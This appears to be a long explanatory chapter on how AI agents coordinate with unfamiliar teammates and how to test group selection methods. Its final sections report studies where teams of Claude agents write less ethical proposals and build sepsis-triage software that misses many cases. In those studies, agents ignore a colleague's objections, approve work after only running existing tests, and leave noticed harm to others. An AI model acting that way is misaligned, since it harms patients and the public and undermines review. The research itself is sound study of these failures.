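Adding up scores across teammates can give too much weight to results with strong ones. Suppose X's team scores 100 with a strong teammate and 10 with a weak one, while Y's team scores 90 and 18. X has the higher total, 110 against 108. But if the best possible partner would have scored 100 and 20, X achieved 100% and 50% of the possible score, while Y achieved 90% with both teammates. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for this research, uses such percentages. Their accuracy depends on the estimate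 of the best possible score, and some agents in the paper's tests beat the estimated maximum.

### Inferring a teammate's type

The main method for adapting to a stranger is to guess what kind of teammate it is. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, describe a general version:

1. List some possible types of teammate. Each type is a program that predicts what such a teammate would do in any situation.
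2. Give each type a starting probability.
3. Watch what the teammate does, and raise the probability of the types that predicted it best.
4. Choose the action with the best expected result, given the current probabilities. If the type is certain, this is the best response to that type.
5. Return to step 3 after the teammate's next action.

Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup together, provides an example. Suppose an agent thinks that its new teammate is equally likely to be a cook, who fetches onions on 80% of trips, or a server, who does so on 30%. The teammate fetches an onion. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a cook becomes

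(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

The agent can now compare its own options by the number of soups the pair would deliver:

| The agent's choice | If the teammate is a cook | If the teammate is a server | Expected before the trip | Expected after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | 10 | 2 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Cook | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.1 |

One trip is enough to make serving the better choice. A second onion would raise the probability of a cook to 0.88.

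The method works quickly if the true type, or one close to it, is on the list. If it isn't, the agent can become confident in something false. Suppose the teammate is a beginner who wanders about and fetches onions on 20 of its first 40 trips. The calculation then gives a probability of more than 99% that the teammate is a server, because it only compares the types on the list and a server is a slightly better match than a cook. The agent will then keep cooking for a teammate who rarely delivers anything.

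The agent can detect this mistake by checking whether the type it considers most likely fits the teammate's behaviour at all. A true server would fetch about 12 onions in 40 trips, and would fetch 20 or more less than 1% of the time. Albrecht and colleagues developed an automatic statistical test for this. They also analysed when an agent can still finish its task despite having the wrong types.

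An agent can also be slow to recognise that a teammate has changed its behaviour. If a cook switches to serving after 40 trips, the old evidence will outweigh the new for a long time. And if the teammate is trying to predict what the agent will do, each has to reason about the other's reasoning.

An agent can build its list of teammate types from experience. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues built PLASTIC, a system that stores either models of past teammates or ways of playing that worked with them, then selects among these as it watches a new team. They tested it with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in simulated football. Independent developers had written these teammates without trying to make them alike, but they were similar enough for PLASTIC to adapt quickly. PLASTIC knew the rules of each game in advance, though, and an agent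 in a new workplace might not know the rules there.

### Why practice with copies creates private conventions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It often trains with copies of itself, which is called self-play. The copies can develop a code that works perfectly between them but that no one else understands.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called Cat & Dog as a test that isolates the problem. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, can guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. If he declines to guess, they gain half a point. Alice can switch on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, without losing points. She can instead remove the wall, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which gains them 1 point.

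Two copies of an agent that practise together can learn that turning a light on means "cat" and earn 10 points every time. Another pair may learn that it means "dog". If Alice comes from the first pair and Bob from the second, Bob always guesses wrong and they lose 10 points each time. If half of all agents use each code, strangers who rely on the light average zero points.

Alice would do better to remove the wall, which leaves 10 − 5 = 5 points. Using the light earns an average of 10q − 10(1 − q) points, where q is the probability that Bob uses the same code as Alice. This exceeds 5 only if q is above 75%, so she should use the light only if she has good reason to expect Bob to read it her way.

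In zero-shot coordination, independently trained agents must cooperate without practising together or communicating first. Their developers may agree on a general training method, but not on conventions for the particular game. The standard test, cross-play, pairs agents from different training runs and compares their results with those from self-play.

Hanabi was an early example of how much an agent's performance can depend on whether it knows its partner. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints about which to play. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that specialised programs scored about 24 out of 25 in two-player self-play but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. In Overcooked, too, agents trained together often settled on arbitrary habits that failed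 with someone new.

### Other-play and varied partners

Other-play, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, discourages private codes by randomly swapping the names of interchangeable things for one player during training. In Cat & Dog, a cat for Alice would sometimes be a dog for Bob. Any code based on the light then earns zero on average, but removing the wall still earns 5 points, so the agents learn to remove the wall.

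In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so an agent can't learn that a red hint means "play your newest card" if its partner may see red as blue. Other-play can't remove every private code, though. Players must put down a 1 before a 2, so the numbers aren't interchangeable, and a code based on them could remain. Hayler and colleagues report that the best specialised methods for zero-shot coordination now score more than 24 points in Hanabi.

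Developers can also train an agent with many different partners. Fictitious Co-Play saves partners from several training runs and at several stages of each, so the agent practices with both weak and strong ones. CoMeDi deliberately creates partners with different conventions.

*JaxAHT* compared such methods on two versions of a food-gathering game, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi. The researchers ran the final tests with teammates they had not used for training or tuning. No method was best on every task. Fictitious Co-Play did surprisingly well compared with newer methods designed to overcome its weaknesses, perhaps because earlier comparisons had given the methods unequal amounts of training.

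The effect of explicitly modelling the teammate also depended on the game. Modelling helped in Overcooked, made little difference in food gathering and lowered scores in small Hanabi. The researchers suggest that it helps in Overcooked because partners must take complementary roles, so the best response to a cook is very different from the best response to a server. In the other games, an ordinary agent may learn enough about its partner without a separate model.

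### Language models as strangers

Hayler and colleagues found that language models often reason badly about partners they have never met, even though their ability to read the rules and reason seems to give them an advantage over these specialised programs. In one game of Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the choice of code was arbitrary, but still switched the light on to mean cat. GPT-5.2 decided that switching the light on naturally meant dog.

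Alphabetical order doesn't give a single answer, because it depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. When models wrote programs to play the game, some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they matched "cat" with "on", although "off" comes first alphabetically. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they matched "cat" with "off".

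Newer models haven't consistently solved this. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials, Grok 4.5 in 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 11%. The much smaller Qwen3-14B almost always removed it. More reasoning helped Opus 5, which never removed the wall at low effort, but it made some smaller models more likely to hallucinate a shared code.

Telling a model that its partner was a copy of itself didn't help either. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time before it was told this, but only about 5% of the time afterward. It could have used the light successfully if it had a stable code, but it switched the light on no matter which animal it saw.

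Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a written principle, which was to avoid any convention that an equally good one could replace. They tested copies of the same model in Cat & Dog and in a similar game with ten rounds:

| Average score | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok with the principle | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | −0.75 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Ten rounds with the same partner | 95.8 | 50 | 82.7 | 50 |

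The principle helped when the players met once and hurt when they had time to learn a code. In ten rounds, Alice could use the light immediately and let Bob learn its meaning from the first result. They would score zero on average in the first round and 10 points in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. The models with the principle instead gave up points to reveal the answer every time.

It could also cause deadlock. In a game where two players had to cross a fragile bridge separately, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, as each player waited for the other to go first. One of them has to go first, even if the choice is arbitrary.

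Language helps strangers work together when both interpret it the same way. In Hint-Guess, a player shows one card to help a partner identify another. Suppose the partner holds a red 1 and a blue 2 and must pick the blue 2, while the player holds a red 1 and a green 3. The player should show the green 3, because showing the red 1 would clearly suggest the partner's red 1. Language models made inferences like this about as well as people had in an earlier study.

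### When strangers can talk

The agents in these games can barely communicate, but Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) let agents talk freely in *The Collaboration Gap*. They tested 32 models on mazes, giving each of two agents a map with about half the squares hidden. The agents had to combine what they knew and agree on every move. Almost all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, even though a single agent with both half-maps could usually solve at least part of the maze.

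One cause was that agents used the same words differently. Two copies of Grok 3 gave positions as pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. The start was at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so neither copy detected the mismatch at first.

When different models were paired, who spoke first could also change the result. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini covered on average 77% of the route when o3 started, but 62% when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 explained its coordinates and map symbols when it started, but partly copied its partner's vaguer style when it went second. Even a single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weaker agents, while bringing in o3 later helped less. Unfamiliar teammates should therefore agree on their terms at the start, as they would in an explicit shared plan.

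Models that worked well with copies of themselves did not always work well with other models. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. But when Claude Sonnet 4 was paired with each of two other models, the mixed pair did better than either model did with its own copy, though this difference was within the margin of error.

### Several strangers at once, and people

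Each additional unfamiliar teammate makes the problem harder. With three possible types and four strangers, an agent has 3⁴ = 81 combinations to plan for. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) defines a version in which a developer controls several members of a team and the number of strangers varies. The controlled agents can rely on one another's habits but must not assume that the strangers share them.

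Ramesh and colleagues tested language models in games of Hanabi with two to five players. The best models averaged about 15 points, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. In mixed teams, one Grok 3 Mini agent joined one to four copies of o4-mini. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. So mixing models didn't cause the collapse in scores that earlier specialised programs had suffered.

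This is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models, and all the agents used the same instructions and format for recording their deductions, which real strangers may not do. The models may also have learned some of the same Hanabi conventions from guides written by people. In a smaller version of the game, Hayler and colleagues found that models applied such conventions inconsistently. The player receiving a hint sometimes assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, even though the player giving the hint had not assumed this.

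Evidence from groups of people and unfamiliar AI agents is scarcer. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of earlier studies, identifies a cluster of 11 studies in which at least three people and AI agents worked together in different roles. Ten of these teams formed only for the task. But the teams differed in many ways besides familiarity, and the review doesn't compare them with teams that had practised together.

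In tests, researchers often replace people with programs that imitate them. For *JaxAHT*, 180 people played 1,299 rounds of the food-gathering game, and the researchers used the records to train a humanlike teammate. Such programs make it practical to run thousands of tests. But a person with an unfamiliar partner may react in ways that a program imitating past games does not, such as losing patience or changing the plan.

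### Adaptability as a selection criterion

Results with familiar partners can mislead a manager who is choosing an agent for a new group. Suppose one agent scores 95 with copies of itself and 60 with unfamiliar teammates, while another scores 85 and 80. The first is better for a group made up entirely of its copies, but the second is better for joining other companies' agents.

To measure how well candidates work with unfamiliar teammates, the manager can give each one the same place in the same set of unfamiliar teams, as Stone and colleagues proposed. Testing ten candidates with 20 teams takes 200 trials before any repeats, whereas ten models can form 252 different teams of five. The set should include both weak and strong teammates, and candidates should sometimes speak first and sometimes follow. The manager should also look at each candidate's worst results, because an average can hide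 a teammate it always fails with.

The score may not carry over to other work. If no training method is best at all of Overcooked, Hanabi and food gathering, an agent that adapts well in one may not adapt well in another. The trials should therefore resemble the real task and include teammates with different priorities if the real team will have them. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that the vast majority of research on ad hoc teamwork assumes that all teammates share a single reward.

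An agent that works well with strangers may still work poorly with copies of itself. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo driverless cars that met at a narrow passage, where each waited for the other to go first. This caution works well with human drivers, who usually go ahead. A manager who plans to use several copies of an agent among strangers should test it with both.

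## Testing whether a group is productive and safe

Every selection method predicts that a certain group will do well, and the prediction can be wrong even when it is based on good data. *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) describes a case at the US Air Force Academy. The academy had assigned earlier students to squadrons at random, so the researchers could estimate how squadron mates affect one another's grades. A program used these estimates to design squadrons that would help the weakest students, and it moved many average students into other squadrons. Half of the new students went into the designed squadrons, and the rest formed a comparison group.

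The weakest students got significantly worse grades in the designed squadrons. They avoided the classmates the researchers wanted them to mix with and mostly spent time with one another. J-PAL's *Peer Group Assignment and Student Achievement in the United States*, a summary of the trial, reports a sample of 2,705 students. Average students gained 0.082 grade points, which J-PAL suggests may be because they had less contact with weaker students.

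The estimates came from randomly assigned squadrons, and students behaved differently in designed ones, so past data can't show whether a selection method works. Testing a method requires forming new groups with it and measuring what they do.

### The test, step by step

1. Choose one main outcome, and the smallest improvement that would be worth having, before seeing any results.
2. Decide what to compare the group with, and which resources both sides may use.
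3. Collect tasks that played no part in choosing or training the groups.
4. Assign people or tasks to the selection methods at random, with enough groups to detect that improvement.
5. Record the result and cost of every run, including the failures.
6. Check every run against safety limits, also set in advance.

The order matters because measuring more outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. If a method has no effect and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual significance test.

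### Four comparisons

| Compare the group with | To find out whether |
|---|---|
| Its best member working alone | the other members add anything |
| One agent with the same amount of computation | the gain comes from teamwork or from extra computation |
| A group chosen at random | selection matters |
| A group chosen by the current method | the new method is worth adopting |

Pappu and colleagues measured the synergy gap, which is how far a group falls short of its best member. The tester should pick the best member using earlier tasks, because whoever scores highest on the test itself has probably also been lucky. For people, the tester can match working time instead of computation, for example by comparing four people working for one day with one person working for four days.

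*PACE* shows how much the second comparison matters. It re-examined nine published studies of language model teams. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these it did not beat a vote among several answers from that model. Most of those 53 wins over a single answer were small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the share of wins that disappear may be lower in other studies.

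The team and the single agent don't have to use exactly the same amount of computation. A team's better result shows that teamwork helped only if the single agent used at least as much computation, but a single agent that does as well with less is enough to show that teamwork didn't help. In one of *PACE*'s experiments, five copies of a model debating for three rounds used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers. If the debate beat a vote among five separate answers, that would therefore be little evidence that debating helped, but losing to the vote would be strong evidence against it.

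Even a win at equal cost may not come from what the members tell one another. *PACE* tested this with a placebo, in which each agent received messages about a different question. On a hidden-profile task with four options, real debate scored 18.2%. A vote with nearly the same number of tokens scored 1%, so the debate looks like a success. But the placebo scored 24.8%, guessing would have scored 25%, and one agent with all the facts scored 92.5%. (The placebo used 48% more tokens than the real debate, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

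A group can also beat random groups just because its members are more accurate. In *Which Models Work Well Together?*, trios chosen for both accuracy and different errors beat random trios by 3.6 points, but trios chosen for accuracy alone beat them by 2.8 points.

The single agent should also get the same tuning as the team. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a tuned team scored 11.2 points more than an untuned agent. Tuning the single agent raised its score by 9.7 points, and the remaining gap of 1.5 points was well within the margin of error. When the team could use two to three times as much computation, the team and the single agent tied.

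A team often differs from a single agent in several ways at once. *The More the Better?* (2026) handles this well in a test on financial memos. A single agent checks each memo against six requirements, while each of three team members checks only two. If the team does better, its members may have benefited from having fewer requirements to check, or from not being distracted by the others. The researchers therefore added a second team, whose members can see the other four requirements but know that someone else is checking those four.

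### Costs and bad days

A buyer needs to know the price as well as the token count, because prices differ so much between suppliers that groups using the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) reports that the cost per task varies by a factor of 5 to 35 at the same accuracy, depending on which models a team uses and where they run.

Averages can also hide rare, severe failures. Suppose one team scores 95 in nine runs out of ten and 20 in the tenth, while another always scores 85. The first has the higher average (87.5), but few hospitals would choose it. A common way to report such failures is the 10th percentile, the score that a tenth of the runs fall below. Estimating it takes many runs, because with only 30 it depends on the worst three or four.

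A group's results need checking even when its members agree. On a test of academic subjects in *PACE*, all the debating agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents answering separately.

### How many groups are enough

If each of 64 four-member teams builds a product, there are 64 results, not 256, because the members of a team succeed or fail together. The group is therefore the unit of analysis, even for outcomes that researchers measure for each person, such as satisfaction, because teammates share the same leader, quarrels and luck.

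Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a formula for how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the group size, and the ICC (intracluster correlation) measures how alike members of the same group are, from 0 to 1. For teams of four with an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so 400 people provide as much information as about 210 independent people.

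Ignoring this can make useless methods look effective. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, a 2016 review, found that 65% of 99 trials that randomised whole groups were at risk of too many false positives. Most of these trials analysed individual-level data without the correction needed for trials with fewer than 40 groups.

For a comparison of two methods, the number of groups per method is roughly

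n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

where d is the difference between the methods, divided by the standard deviation of the groups' results. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For half a standard deviation, the formula gives 63, and an exact calculation gives 64. With teams of four, that is 512 people for both methods together.

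In *Things I Have Learned (So Far)*, the psychologist Jacob Cohen recalls learning as a student that 30 was the proper number of cases per group. He later worked out that this gives only a 47% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. A friend used 20 cases per group, which gives a 33% chance. The friend found nothing significant and went on to attack a branch of psychoanalytic theory. The experiment by Hastings and colleagues used 55 student teams and had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

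A difference of half a standard deviation is probably too much to expect. Naqvi and colleagues report that when education researchers compare two active teaching methods, the difference is often only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. If selection methods differ by similar amounts, detecting even a difference of 0.3 would take 176 groups per method, and detecting 0.2 would take 394. Naqvi and colleagues also advise treating published effects as upper limits, because small studies tend to be published only when they overestimate the effect.

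AI teams make large samples practical, and two teams can attempt the same tasks. In this paired design, 34 tasks are enough to detect an average difference of half the standard deviation of the differences. But running one chosen team on a thousand tasks tests only that team. To test the method that chose it, researchers have to use the method many times, on different pools of candidates or different kinds of task.

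A program that divides a whole class can create a few excellent teams by leaving the weak students together. To avoid being misled by this, the tester can split the class at random, let each method divide one half, and include every team from both halves in the comparison.

### When the outcome takes years

Saxena's measures for a university class, such as graduation rates, take years to collect, but the small number of classes is an even bigger obstacle. A university admits one class a year, so comparing two methods with 64 classes each would take 128 years. The university would still have no outcomes for the applicants it rejected.

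Universities could share the work, or a single university could run a smaller test, for example by dividing the students it has admitted into dozens of seminar or housing groups, as the Air Force Academy did with its squadrons. This would show whether a method forms good groups from a given class, but not whether it admits the right class.

The university can also use an early outcome to predict a late one. First-year grades and dropout rates are available within months, and records of past classes show how well they predict graduation. But a program chosen for its effect on the early outcome may improve only that outcome. For example, a method that groups students who choose easy courses would raise first-year grades but do little for their careers. The university should therefore announce at the start that it will measure both outcomes, use the early one for provisional decisions, and keep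 following the first groups until they graduate.

### More effective and less aligned

A test that measures only productivity can favour a dangerous team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of Claude models with a single copy of the same model on 12 tasks. Ten were to write business proposals, and were based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. In one, the client wanted a regional bank to earn more from loans, which a real lender had done through discrimination. The other two were to build software that recommends news articles and software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

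A language model scored the proposals for business value, and for ethics as Anthropic's published principles for Claude define it. For the software, the researchers measured the results directly. This table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale of 100 points:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | +55.0 | −48.3 | +6.2 | −4.5 |
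| News recommendations | +8.7 | −14.2 | +9.8 | −14.2 |
| Sepsis treatment | +16.3 | −15.4 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap on two of the tasks and left it unchanged on the third.

Single agents refused more of the questionable requests than teams did, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score, but excluding all refusals narrowed the ethics gap by only about a fifth. Refusals also received low business scores, so part of the teams' business lead came from accepting work that a single agent turned down. Human raters, judging 74 proposals without knowing their source, also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical (0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1).

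The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider ethics, whereas a single agent handled the whole problem. When an agent objected, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

Not every model fits this pattern. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. With GPT-5 mini, a single agent was often more effective than a team, because team members failed to send emails in the right format.

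### One manager and eight coders

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines the cause of this gap and ways to close it. The software team in the study had one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The manager split the job into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders shared a workspace but couldn't message one another.

In the sepsis task, the team received 400 patient records and had to write a program that decides whether to treat or discharge each patient. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a patient with untreated sepsis dies. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

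No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within budget. The researchers tested each program on 100 new patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases means treating at least 27 people, which costs $1,445 per patient even if the program treats nobody else. The budget covers treatment for only 14 people, half the number with sepsis.

The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches. In the news task, it is the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation. With about 30 runs for each model and type of team, the teams' average scores differed from those of a single agent by these amounts, in percentage points:

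| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

A gap of 59 points means 16 or 17 more missed cases out of 28. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news, so a manager who had tested it only on news would have missed the gap on sepsis. The design of the team also matters. Opus 4.1's gap on sepsis was 5 points here and 15 in the earlier study, where coders had to approve one another's work.

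### Did everyone leave it to someone else?

Psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility since the 1960s: people are less likely to help in an emergency when others who could help are present. To look for a similar effect among AI agents, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any saw that it was harming patients, and whether any then tried to fix it.

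With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams, even though a team had nine agents who could have done them. Some agents who noticed the harm said that fixing it was another agent's job, argued that it didn't need fixing, or said nothing.

The researchers then compared teams and single agents after adjusting for these three behaviours. On sepsis, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. Attempting a fix accounted for most of the reduction. This is partly automatic, because a program that someone has tried to fix will usually catch more cases. On news, the three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that could have been chance.

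An experimental change gives stronger evidence. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, the average score on sepsis rose by 26 points. With this change, agents using Mythos Preview tested the program and fixed harm about as often as a single agent does.

The cause may still be simpler than the psychological term suggests. Each coder was told to build one part and had no way to contact the other coders. Developers often want an agent to stay within its assigned job, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work can also do damage. However, *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a bystander effect in language models even when the agents exchange no messages.

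Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, use the term differently, to mean that several agents could each have prevented an outcome, so no one of them is solely to blame. They prove that this is sometimes unavoidable when agents decide one after another and each has a real say. Their remedy also gives one agent authority over the outcome, but their proof is about blame, not whether anyone will act.

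### What closed the gap

These are the average gains over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models:

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and safety document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder with authority to change any file. For the safety document, the manager wrote down the whole system's safety requirements before dividing the work. The document seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious, though it didn't make them test more often. The gains from the group chat on sepsis and from the safety lead on news were within the margin of error.

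Using both remedies was the most reliable option and also improved the worst runs. But on news, it recovered only about two thirds of the average gap.

Reviews by separate agents, other coders or the manager did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions mentioned safety. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system also failed, and so did telling coders to report problems to the manager. Making everyone responsible may have changed little because each coder could still expect one of the other seven to act.

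The researchers also tried the successful remedies on business proposals. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command was enough to raise the team's ethics score above the single agent's.

### How far the safety results reach

Both studies used tasks in which safety and business goals conflict. In the sepsis task, teams with low safety scores usually kept closer to their budgets, so the safety gap between teams and single agents shows that they made different trade-offs. It doesn't show that teams would be less safe when safety and business goals don't conflict. In the news task, only 45 of the 90 test articles were genuine, so any full list of 50 was at least 10% misinformation and couldn't meet the 5% safety goal.

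In both studies, every team consisted of copies of one model, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. A team of different models might include a member that notices what the others miss, or one that the others learn to ignore.

Some comparisons also leave out many runs. When the instructions for the business proposals put profit first, a single Sonnet 4.6 agent produced no proposal in up to 124 of 150 runs, presumably often because it refused. The researchers could score only the remaining runs, which may have had the least objectionable requests.

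Finally, both studies measure teams against a single agent, which isn't always the right standard. An agent that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis but spend four times the budget, so a team that fell ten points short of it might be the better choice. A team that matched a careless agent would still be dangerous. A hospital should therefore also set its own limits before the test, such as how many missed cases it will accept and how much it can spend, and reject any team or single agent that exceeds them.
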